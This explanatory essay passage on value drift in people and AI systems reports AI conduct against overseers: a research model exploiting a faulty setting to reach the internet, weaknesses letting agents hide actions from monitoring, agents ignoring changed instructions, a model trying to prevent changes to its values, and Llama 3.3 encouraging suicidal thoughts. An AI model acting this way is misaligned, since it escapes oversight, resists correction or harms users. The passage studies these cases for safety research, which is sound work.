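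Many critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. One commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it accountable. Another said that people had made career decisions because of the pledge. A third objected that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected major revisions and had seen few specific examples of who promised what.

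Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now consider every developer's safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, but came to think it was better to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise the company would not keep. They still worried that other companies would use Anthropic's policy as an excuse to weaken their own.

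### Values, beliefs or competition

The change in behaviour has several possible explanations, as it did with the doctor who stopped paying for malaria nets. Karnofsky mostly attributes it to a change in beliefs. He had expected tests to show fairly clearly when models became dangerous. But nine months after Anthropic adopted stricter protections because it could no longer show that the risk was low, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Someone could reasonably learn from that without caring any less about safety.

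New beliefs about rivals explain less of the change. In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on the original idea, and METR's introduction to it already discussed what a company should do if others rushed ahead. Anthropic also said in 2026 that the situation it feared had not arisen, so if competition caused the change, Anthropic was acting on a forecast.

One way to test the competition explanation is to see whether restraint returns when the pressure eases. In the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. A costly delay under those conditions would suggest that the company's values had lasted. Repeatedly finding reasons to say that it had no significant lead would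 count against that conclusion. But Anthropic decides whether it has a lead, so outsiders would need to see the evidence. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), revised in July, still lists these promises on its contents page.

A change in values would be harder to see. The best evidence would be private records from 2023 of what leaders and staff said they would do if rivals refused to pause, together with the same people's answers now. Researchers would also have to separate people who changed their minds from people who joined later, because hiring can shift a company's values even if nobody's views change. One commenter pointed out that the company's leaders stand to become very rich when it goes public. Comparing employees who own shares with similar employees who don't might show how much a financial stake affects values, although the two groups probably differ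 in other ways.

It is also possible that the company's intentions never changed. Karnofsky wrote that a voluntary pause was never a core goal for him, and that he doesn't believe such a policy would make any leading AI company slow down much on its own. The discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Yudkowsky as saying he had never given the policy any credence, though a reader asked where he had said so beforehand. If they are right, the pledge overstated the company's intentions from the start. Karnofsky's earlier self would then have endorsed the revision, but the employees who asked others to hold the company to its word might not have.

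Judging by the public record, competition and new beliefs are enough to explain the change, but that record contains little that would reveal a change in values. Defenders of the long reflection can fairly say that Anthropic was trying to hold back alone, while their proposal assumes that everyone would hold back. That assumption makes it harder to avoid Hanson's question about who would enforce the agreement.

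### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

A second developer did pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for less than a month. The pause followed an incident in September, when a research model took advantage of a faulty setting and got some access to the internet. OpenAI tightened its security and cut off internet access, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, and OpenAI announced this on 23 October.

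OpenAI says it ended the pause because it had fixed the problem. If so, it could have stopped and restarted without any change in its values. Competition could still have affected how soon it judged its repairs good enough. On 22 October, two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

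Outsiders could learn more from the next pause if the company published its conditions for restarting on the day it stopped and let someone else check whether it had met them. If it loosened the conditions just after a rival released a better model, competition would be the likely cause. Its own standards would probably have slipped if it loosened them without such pressure and without learning anything new about the risk.

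## People who judge AI systems while living with them

A company that decides for itself when it is safe to resume training depends on its own standards not changing. Developers who train an AI system on human ratings similarly depend on the raters' standards staying the same while the system changes. In a common method, people compare two responses from a model and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the first model until its responses score well.

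People who rate AI systems' answers also use these systems. In a hypothetical case, Priya is paid to compare answers to questions about family quarrels. She and the other raters slightly prefer answers that support the questioner, so the assistant trained on their ratings takes the questioner's side a little too often. Priya also asks this assistant about her own difficult brother. After a year of reading that her anger is justified, she finds cutting off a relative more reasonable than she used to. She rates answers accordingly, and the next version of the assistant is trained on those ratings.

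An invented example shows why this loop is hard to notice. Suppose each round of training leaves the assistant's views 1 unit beyond the raters' in the flattering direction, and the raters then move a tenth of the way towards the assistant before the next round. The raters shift by 0.1 unit a round, or 10 units after 100 rounds, but whenever the developers compare the assistant with its current raters, they find the same small gap of 1 unit. If friends or old books pulled the raters back each round by 5% of their distance from the start, the raters would settle 2 units from where they started.

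### Raters who disagree with themselves

People's moral judgements are unsteady even when no AI system influences them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list. The results cover 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 choices. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the position of the patients.

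The simpler of the researchers' two measures of instability was how often someone departed from their own usual answer to a repeated pair. If someone chose patient A eight times out of ten, their instability for that pair was 20%. The average ranged from about 6% to 20% and was higher for pairs with more trade-offs. People who weighed more of the facts were less consistent, as were people who took longer to answer, though to a lesser extent.

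For the other measure, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session. They applied the models from two sessions to 10,000 random pairs of patients and checked how often they agreed, after allowing for chance. Agreement was lower when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). The models would also differ somewhat even if nobody had changed, because sixty choices are not many for estimating how someone weighs eight facts.

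Instability made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues compared the 153 people who were unstable on both measures with the 147 who were stable on both. The error rate for the unstable group was 5 percentage points higher when the researchers fine-tuned a language model on everyone's answers together, and 16 points higher with one of the methods that trained a separate model for each person. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because if someone departs from her usual answer one time in five, a program that always predicts her usual answer will be wrong one time in five. But predictions for the unstable group also tended to get worse the further a question came after the training data, which suggests that some of these people were changing and not just answering erratically.

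### Telling noise from a change of mind

Suppose Anna and Ben each see the same pair of patients ten times. Anna chooses patient A five times and then patient B five times. Ben also chooses each patient five times, but in no particular order. Their instability scores are identical, and a system that averages their answers will treat both as undecided.

That is probably right for Ben. When answers are noisy, developers should collect more, give no special weight to the latest, and use training methods that tolerate errors. Anna may have realised halfway through that she had been punishing patients for their drinking, and decided this was unfair. If so, her later answers are her considered view, and averaging them with the earlier ones would preserve a judgement she has rejected. But if she had only grown tired and stopped reading the line about drinking, giving extra weight to her recent answers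 would be a mistake.

This ambiguity appeared in the study, where the people whose answers were most stable came to rely more heavily on the facts they considered most important. They might have been working out what they really thought, or saving effort. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons. One could show Anna both sets of answers on a day when she is rested and ask which she stands by. This would be a modest test for endorsed change, although it lets the later Anna decide.

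### How far a conversation moves people

The best evidence on how AI systems change opinions comes from four experiments with 6,923 people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, hold a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and then rate their agreement again. AI systems instructed to persuade moved people about 13 points further than a neutral chat did. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for them, moved people about 8 points further than the neutral chat.

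The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who re-rated their policy views five to ten months after the conversation, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the experiment on charitable giving, a conversation with an AI system had raised donations from a £1 bonus by about 21 pence. When the same people received another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect.

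It is reassuring that a single conversation has only a small effect on opinion after most of a year, but many people talk to an assistant every day. Suppose each conversation closes a tenth of the gap between a person's view and the assistant's, and a fifth of the accumulated shift fades each month. At that rate, about 11% of a single shift would remain after ten months, close to the 14% that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. Someone who had one such conversation a month would never get much more than a third of the way to the assistant's view, while someone who had one every day would end up about 93% of the way there. Real conversations on one topic would soon become repetitive and less persuasive, so 93% is surely too high. The researchers list repeated conversations as a question for future work.

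The experiments also suggest why raters might not notice the influence. The AI systems persuaded people largely by making many factual claims, about 37 in a conversation. When the researchers limited the systems to messages of human length at human typing speed, they made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. A rater who comes to believe a false claim this way will use it, without knowing it is false, when she next rates an answer.

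These systems had instructions to persuade, which ordinary assistants usually don't have. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research in which chatbots shifted political views without such instructions. They also cite work on moral advice by Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), which concluded that people defer to an AI system "but not blindly". Earlier studies of AI persuasion had stopped following up after one or two months.

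### Asking an assistant who is right

Outside experiments, some people ask an assistant for moral verdicts. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such requests in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the team had a Claude model classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones.

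They rated each conversation's potential to distort the user's value judgements by how far the user had delegated moral questions to the assistant. Severe cases, in which users handed over such questions systematically, made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. In one group of conversations about romantic relationships, people repeatedly asked whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. The assistant called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told some users to leave, and users rarely pushed back.

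A person can delegate a judgement and still hold the value behind it. A man who asks an assistant whether he was unfair to his wife evidently cares about fairness, and he may accept the answer because it is correct. Sharma and colleagues found no case in the main sample where an assistant had demonstrably distorted someone's value judgement. But they could detect such distortion only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation, and a person whose values had shifted would have no reason to complain.

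In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average. Approval was well below average where there were signs, often expressions of regret, that users had made judgements or taken actions at odds with their values. Ratings given on the spot therefore reward the delegation and don't capture any regret that comes later. Assistants trained on such ratings would learn to give more verdicts.

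The training may weaken this effect. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test conversations meant to lead an assistant to take over the user's judgement and generated up to 32 responses to each. They then used a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best. The chosen responses took over the user's judgement about as often as randomly chosen ones did. The preference model did not amplify the problem, as raw user approval might have, but it did little to reduce it.

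### A new opinion or a new value

None of these results shows that an AI system has lastingly changed what anyone cares about. A voter who comes to support a new housing policy after reading 37 claims about rents may still want what she wanted before, which is for her children to afford a home. The number of claims predicted how much people's views shifted, so much of the effect was probably on their beliefs. The donations are closer to a test of values, because people gave up money for strangers. But the conversations included facts about what a donation achieves, so changed beliefs could explain the donations too, and the effect had disappeared within five months.

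The studies also differ in how long they followed people. The kidney experiment lasted about two weeks and involved no AI influence. The Claude researchers saw each conversation separately, without following anyone over time. Only Hackenburg and colleagues waited long enough to see whether a change lasted, but they asked about policies and donations. To find value drift, someone would have to give the same people a questionnaire like Schwartz's for years while recording how they used AI systems. This would probably need a large sample, because most of the year-to-year change in the Dutch panel's scores was noise.

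### Penalising a shift before it happens

Recommender systems are programs that choose what appears in someone's feed. A recommender trained to maximise clicks over many months does better if its users become easier to please, so it has an incentive to change what they like. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes estimating and limiting such changes before anyone deploys the system.

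The researchers train a model on records of what past users saw and chose. The model infers a user's current preferences and predicts their next choice. The researchers then use it to simulate the user with the new recommender. They add each predicted choice to the user's history as if it had happened, predict the next one, and repeat this for as many steps as they want to look ahead.

They compare the predicted preferences with a "safe shift", a change in preferences that the designers are willing to trust. For each item the user picks, they take its value under the preferences the recommender would give him, subtract its value under the safe ones, and add up the differences. Suppose Tom values cookery videos at 6 and angry political clips at 2, but after months of the new recommender he would value the clips at 9. If his safe preferences are his original ones, each clip he watches adds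 7 to the total. A cookery video that he would value at 6 either way adds nothing. Designers can penalise the recommender for a high total during training, which reduces its reward for clicks it gets by changing the user's preferences.

In simulations, a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove a varied group of users towards nearly the same preferences. One that considered only the next click did so less. On the researchers' measure, the long-term recommender scored 35% worse than the short-term one, which scored 40% worse than one trained with the penalty. The simulated users followed an existing theory of how preferences change, so the method still needs a trial with real people. Carroll and colleagues also accept that it will penalise some harmless changes, since nobody can list all the safe ones.

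Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, extend the idea to AI systems in general. They want developers to regulate how a system affects the way people's preferences develop, and propose five constraints. A system should not set someone's short-term wants against their deeper commitments. The person should approve of the eventual outcome. The system should keep its influence within limits and should not make factual errors worse. When it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

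The limit on influence resembles Carroll's penalty. At each step, it uses the estimated distance between the person's expected preferences with the AI system and with some baseline policy. The distance at any step may not exceed a fixed maximum, and the total over all steps may not exceed a separate limit. Because the formula uses expected preferences, it can miss opposite changes that cancel out on average. A system equally likely to make someone much more religious or much less religious might leave her expected preferences unchanged and pass. Measuring the distance in each possible future and limiting the average would catch this.

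Requiring approval at the end has a more familiar weakness. Kanwal and Tran assess approval using the person's final preferences, and someone whom a system has thoroughly reshaped will tend to approve of the result. The limit on influence has to catch such cases. But the proposal is a framework without experiments, and it leaves open how large the limits should be and which baseline to use.

### Comparison groups and repeated questions

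A simpler way to estimate influence is to compare people who use AI systems with people who don't. People who choose to avoid them probably differ in other ways, so researchers would have to assign people at random. Kanwal and Tran describe such an experiment with Facebook before the 2018 American elections. People who gave up the site followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

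The same design could work for assistants. Researchers might pay a random half of a group to avoid them for a year and question everyone about their values before and after. If the users moved 6 points on some value and the abstainers moved 4, AI use would account for about 2 of the users' 6 points. But abstainers still read posts that AI systems wrote and talk to friends who use assistants, so part of their 4 points might also come from AI, and the 2-point estimate would leave that out. This contamination will grow, and if Dai is right that the world itself will soon be alien, there may eventually be no group with little exposure to compare with.

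Developers can also question their own raters repeatedly, as in the kidney experiment, where repeated pairs appeared twice in each session as well as across sessions. If raters contradict themselves 10% of the time within a session and contradict their answers from a year ago 16% of the time, the 10% is mostly noise, and the extra 6 points are a rough sign that something has changed. Developers would need to begin before the raters have spent long with the system, and include questions whose answers never enter the training data. They would then know that the raters' judgments had changed, but not whether the AI system had caused the change.

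### Whose earlier preferences to protect

All these methods compare people's present preferences with a baseline of earlier or imagined ones, which someone has to choose. Carroll and colleagues considered two baselines: the preferences a user had at the start, which they call very crude because people change anyway, and the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that showed items at random. In their simulation, preferences under the random recommender drifted in the opposite direction from where the other recommenders pushed them. A user whose preferences never changed could therefore look safe by the first baseline and manipulated by the second. A random feed also has its own influence, because what it shows depends on what people have uploaded.

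Existing training methods make this choice implicitly. According to a 2024 analysis by Carroll, Foote and others, which Kanwal and Tran summarise, systems that imitate people's behaviour favour the preferences those people had when they demonstrated it, while systems trained on ratings favour whatever the raters think after they have dealt with the system. Carroll, Foote and others also considered avoiding the choice by allowing only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might come to have. Doing nothing always passes this test and often little else does, so a system that followed it would be safe but nearly useless.

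Some people's earlier preferences are also poor ones to protect. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. They suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human one, because people expect a tutor to change what a pupil cares about. A child who has talked to AI assistants since she was three has no measurable preferences from before AI. A system could use her parents' preferences instead, but she might reasonably object to being held to them.

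Developers also have to choose a date for the baseline. If they fix it permanently, they risk a kind of lock-in, with people's judgements from 2026 constraining those of 2060. If they update it every year and allow 2 points of influence each time, a system can move people 40 points in twenty years without breaking the rule, because each change is small enough to be acceptable on its own, as in the earlier example of the series of Armstrongs.

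A reasonable compromise is to keep the old judgements on record, together with the reasons people gave for them, and use them as a warning. Yudkowsky suggested that distant future selves should have a strong power to warn and a weak power to command, and past selves could have the same. If raters in 2036 disagreed sharply with the answers from 2026, developers would ask the raters why before training on the new ratings. Raters who had learned something could usually say what it was. The people reviewing their reasons would also have lived with AI systems for ten years, so it would help them to read the reasons from 2026 as well.

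## AI agents on long tasks

People who rate AI systems change because their lives continue while they do the work. A language model need not change in this way, because training sets its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and they stay the same until someone trains it again. The file that holds them could be identical in ten years, so an AI system might seem able to provide the stability that people lack.

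An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by itself using tools such as a web browser. In practice, its goals can shift. As it works, it keeps reading a growing record of what it has done, and this record affects what it does next. Developers also retrain models or let agents update themselves, and any update may change what the system pursues. An agent that can reconsider its plans might also reconsider its goals. Researchers know a fair amount about change during a task, less about change over successive updates, and very little about change through reflection.

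### A fund manager under pressure

Goal drift, an agent's departure from its assigned goal, is easiest to measure when every action clearly serves one goal or another. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, therefore had four models manage a fictional investment fund. They used the system prompt, the operator's instructions at the start of the record, to assign the agent the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step was one quarter of trading.

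The agent then received news articles about more successful competitors and emails from unhappy investors, all favouring the other goal. None contained a direct instruction to change its goal. The drift score compared its purchases with those in a run without pressure. If it put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure but only 60% under pressure, it would score 0.2.

When the prompt only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93 over 30 quarters, and agents told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case. The most effective messages appealed to the agent's training to be helpful, honest and harmless, for example by describing pensioners who needed better returns.

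In a harder test, the agent had instructions to pursue profits temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Agents were more likely to hold on to stocks in polluting companies than to buy new ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, bought almost only the right stocks but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones.

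Arike and colleagues tested whether the agents drifted only because so much text separated them from their instructions. When they replaced the period of profit-seeking with one long message that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared. When they instead filled the context with meaningless replies from the agent, drift grew with the number of replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

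### Newer models and inherited drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted over 30 quarters. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

Each model then received the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and managed the fund for the next ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal. When the record was longer and included a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered within ten quarters. Most of the others invested new money correctly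 but kept the old stocks.

In another test, the researchers replaced the profit goal in the system prompt with the emissions goal after 15 quarters, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profits. Their behaviour was stable but no longer matched their instructions. An operator who wants to correct an agent needs its behaviour to change when its instructions do.

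Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room. They told agents to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while pressuring them to treat the sickest first. Most models resisted the pressure over 45 steps, and most recovered well after being given the record of a drifting agent. The choices were simpler than in the trading task, which may explain the different results. Goal drift can also be an improvement, since many people would prefer an agent that abandoned the instruction to favour insured patients.

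### The pull of earlier training

An agent's training can pull it away from the goal in its prompt. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 12 programming requests in random order, along with an instruction that favoured one value over another. One such instruction was to write passwords directly into the code for convenience. In some runs, the code included comments with arguments against the instruction.

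GPT-5 mini at first followed an instruction to put speed ahead of security. Under pressure from the comments, it broke the instruction more and more often, and in every run by the ninth request. It drifted little when the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar asymmetry in two of the three conflicts. Grok Code Fast 1 differed in that comments could get it to stop protecting users' privacy.

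A developer might approve of an agent that refuses an instruction to put passwords in code, but an operator who had a good reason for the instruction might not. Saebo and colleagues point out that an attacker with access to the code could exploit the same tendency by inventing a security concern to make an agent ignore a legitimate instruction.

A model's style also tends to return to what it learned in training. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) studied 100-turn conversations with models told to be sarcastic or cold. The sarcastic models became less hostile and the cold ones warmer, as each moved towards its usual style.

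This resembles the anchor model, with training as the anchor. An instruction moves the agent away from its usual behaviour, and the agent then moves part of the way back. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that drift also levelled off in text-rewriting tasks and simulated customer conversations, and that reminders of the goal lowered the level at which it settled. Models of drift as a random walk, in which nothing pulls the agent back, give a different result. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes simulations by Lam and colleagues that produced marked divergence after about 1,000 interactions, a number it treats as a rough order of magnitude. The conversations in which drift levelled off were much shorter than the months an agent might one day work, so they don't rule out slower drift.

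### Changes of personality

Persona drift is a model's gradual departure from the personality its developer or operator gave it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Li and colleagues proposed that the system prompt loses influence as the conversation gets longer. A tendency to please the user may add to the drift.

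The longest records come from programming. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions and tested 23 models at 12 points in one session of 9,643 agent steps. At each point, they asked a copy of the model an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. Another copy answered the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. A judging model then scored each reply from 0 to 3 on how closely it resembled a standard assistant's.

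After the real session, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than after the filler. Where one copy said it had no preferences, the other might choose Python. Across the larger collection, the change was already present at the first measurement and shrank slightly afterwards, so it did not build up steadily over thousands of steps. Records from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, which suggests that the models were responding to programming records in general rather than to the experience of one particular session.

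The size of the shift is uncertain. In the larger collection, the main judge's scores showed an average gap of 0.165 points with Claude Sonnet 5, but scores from five judges differed even on the direction of the gap, and their pooled estimate was about 1% of the scale. In a later extension, the gap was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and almost zero for GPT-6. Ding and colleagues measure only how a model talks, and a model may write that it likes Python while pursuing the same goals as before.

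In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three openly available models while the models answered normally and while they played 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a bard. The researchers subtracted the average activity in the roles from the normal activity to get a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it measures how much the model is behaving as its usual assistant.

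Conversations about programming and writing kept the models near their usual position on the axis. Simulated therapy sessions and philosophical discussions about AI moved them well away from it within 15 turns. The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. This suggests that the models respond largely to their present situation, with little sign of a random walk.

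The shift can still be dangerous. Models further from the assistant end were more likely to answer a harmful request on the next turn, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. In one long conversation, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

### Memory and successive updates

When a record becomes too long, an agent may save a summary and work from that. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summaries can distort an agent's memory. Suppose a manager asks an agent to avoid one supplier until a dispute ends. The agent might omit the dispute from its next summary, and in a later one write only that the manager dislikes foreign suppliers. It could then follow its memory faithfully and still act against the manager's wishes. Notes passed between copies of an emulated worker could be distorted in the same way.

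In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), researchers gave several models a memory of past successes and failures. Some then behaved unsafely in a test, though none did without the memory. Agents also exploited shortcuts that had earned good results before. A single stored incident could cause the problem, whereas repeated updates to a model's parameters produced a cumulative decline.

*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes how a decline in rule-following can suddenly become lasting. An agent that usually follows a rule occasionally breaks it, earns a higher reward, and becomes more likely to break it again. After enough rewarded violations, it breaks the rule persistently. In a group, other agents can copy the successful strategy.

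An agent can become unsafe without an attacker. *SEABench* (2026) uses the term "endogenous misalignment" for cases in which an agent's own updates make it unsafe while it responds to realistic feedback from users. The test compares the agent before any updates with the same agent after many, on tasks that come with safety rules. Developers could measure drift over training the same way if they keep the original version.

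### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal use the term "Alignment Drift Hypothesis" for the idea that an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even with selection by fixed and unreliable tests. The hypothesis draws on an analogy with entropy. Gas released in one corner of a room spreads out because far more arrangements of its molecules fill the room than stay in the corner. Similarly, there are far more ways for a capable system to have the wrong goals than the right ones. If modifications change its goals without much regard to which are right, most of the changes will lead away from the goals it started with.

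Developers do care which goals are right, so a counting argument for the hypothesis has to allow for their tests. It can be put as three claims:

1. Most of the possible systems that would pass a fixed and unreliable test are misaligned.
2. As modifications accumulate, the system depends less on its aligned starting point and becomes more like a random choice from the systems that pass.
3. Developers will make enough modifications for the starting point to stop mattering.

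The first claim depends on how one counts. Training doesn't choose at random from every possible program, and most systems that behave well on varied tests may do so because they have good goals. The second claim fails if something carries the original goals forward. An aligned system might do this by helping to check its successor. The third is less worrying if the tests improve as the systems do, because the hypothesis assumes that the tests stay fixed.

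Clymer and his co-authors doubt that the hypothesis holds for current agents, and the experiments on long tasks mostly support them. Newer models usually resist pressure, and much of the measured drift levels off. But those experiments kept the models' parameters fixed. Experiments on agents that update themselves gave less reassuring results, and they covered far fewer modifications than the hypothesis involves.

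### Ten thousand simulated agents

In the simulation by Clymer and his co-authors, drift slowed because checks removed the fast drifters and the replacements resembled the agents that had lasted. Simple arithmetic shows why alignment then falls only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Suppose the agents' chances of drifting at each step are initially spread evenly between zero and some maximum. After t steps, the average chance among agents that are still aligned is about 1/t, or roughly 1% a step after 100 steps and 0.1% after 1,000.

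If the checks miss one drifting agent in a hundred, hidden misalignment grows by about 0.01/t at step t. The total after t steps is about 0.01 times the natural logarithm of t, so each tenfold increase in the number of steps, such as from 100 to 1,000 or from 1,000 to 10,000, lowers alignment by a little over two percentage points.

The table uses invented chances of drift to show when this slowing fails. In every row, the average chance starts at 5% per step and the checks miss one case in a hundred.

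| Chance of drifting at each step | Aligned after 100 steps | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0% to 10% | 98% | 95% | 93% |
| Spread evenly from 1% to 9% | 97% | 87% | 34% |
| 5% for every agent | 95% | 61% | 1% |

In the second row, selection can't reduce the average chance below 1%, so hidden misalignment eventually builds up at a steady rate. In the last row, all agents are equally unstable, so selection can't favor more stable ones.

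This matters because a company usually runs many copies of one model. If the copies do similar work, they will have nearly the same chance of drifting, as in the last row. Drift could also speed up again if a new training method made steady agents unstable, or if the checks began to miss more cases. The result is encouraging only if agents differ in how steady they are and pass their steadiness on to their replacements.

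### Agents that reconsider their goals

In 2024, before agents could manage very long tasks, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues asked in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* whether getting better at such tasks might make an agent's goals less stable. They picture the agent's plan as a stack, in which each step serves the one before it. An agent that wants to help a company may decide to cut its costs, to compare suppliers in order to cut costs, and to repair a spreadsheet in order to compare suppliers. If the spreadsheet turns out to be useless, a good agent will "step back" and choose a different way to compare suppliers.

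They proposed a general rule that the agent should step back if planning again from some level of the stack, with everything it now knows, would change what it does next. They called this counterfactual priority change. The agent wastes time reaching the same plan again if it steps back earlier, or working on a plan it will abandon if it steps back later.

The danger of an agent reconsidering its plans at every level is that it would also reconsider its top-level goals, including its reason for helping the company it works for. An agent's goals are reflectively stable if it would keep them when given the choice to change them. An agent whose goals are not reflectively stable may work reliably for months only because it has never examined them. It might examine them sooner as it gets better at reconsidering plans.

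Lucassen and colleagues tested parts of this argument on GPT-3.5 and several versions of GPT-4. In one experiment, they gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 quadratic equations that would not factor neatly, and told the models to try factoring first and switch to the quadratic formula if necessary. They interrupted the work at intervals to ask whether the model should switch. GPT-4 became more likely to answer yes shortly before it actually switched, as the rule predicts, but GPT-3.5 did not.

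In a second experiment, models chose repeatedly between three levers with different average payouts. GPT-3.5 did worst, but there was no clear ranking among the versions of GPT-4, and none reliably settled on the best lever.

The third experiment looked for circular preferences among cards in the game Dominion, such as preferring card A to card B, B to C, and C to A. GPT-4 had fewer than GPT-3.5. When the researchers pointed one out, GPT-4 always chose to remove it, while GPT-3.5 sometimes kept it.

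These results are now mainly of historical interest, and they were weak evidence even then. Different wordings of the question about switching gave conflicting answers, and the researchers had to choose one arbitrarily. Removing a contradiction between playing cards is also very different from giving up a concern for people. The researchers noted that GPT-4's more consistent preferences might mean it was approaching a stable set of goals under which people could still correct it.

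Later experiments provide only indirect evidence about the argument. In the test where the system prompt changed, the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length usually adopted the new goal, while the standard version did not. In that case, reflection brought the agent back to its instructions. But Lu and colleagues found that pressing a model to reflect on its own nature moved it away from its usual persona. Arike and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which a model sometimes tried to prevent changes to its values without being told to.

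That experiment fits Omohundro's view that a system with a goal will protect it. The argument about stepping back applies better to a system with many partly conflicting goals, which may have to give some up to make the rest consistent. If it then builds a successor, aims useful for almost any purpose, such as gaining resources, could survive more easily than concern for people. A system might also guard its values deliberately, as Turner suggested, but it would have to know which were worth guarding. None of these experiments followed an agent until it examined its highest goal and decided whether to keep it.

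### Detecting and correcting drift

The most direct way to check for value drift is to ask a system the same questions about its values repeatedly. People remember the questions, which can affect their later answers. Ding and colleagues avoided this problem with an AI agent by copying its record at a chosen point, questioning the copy and then discarding it, so the original session continued unaffected.

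Each answer also needs a comparison. A copy with an empty record shows how the system behaved at the start, and a copy with filler of equal length helps separate the effect of the record's content from that of its length. For a retrained system, the comparison should include the oldest saved version, as it would for an emulated worker. An agent's stated goals should also be checked against its behavior. In the trading experiments the two agreed fairly well, since the models that drifted most were also the most likely to state the wrong goal.

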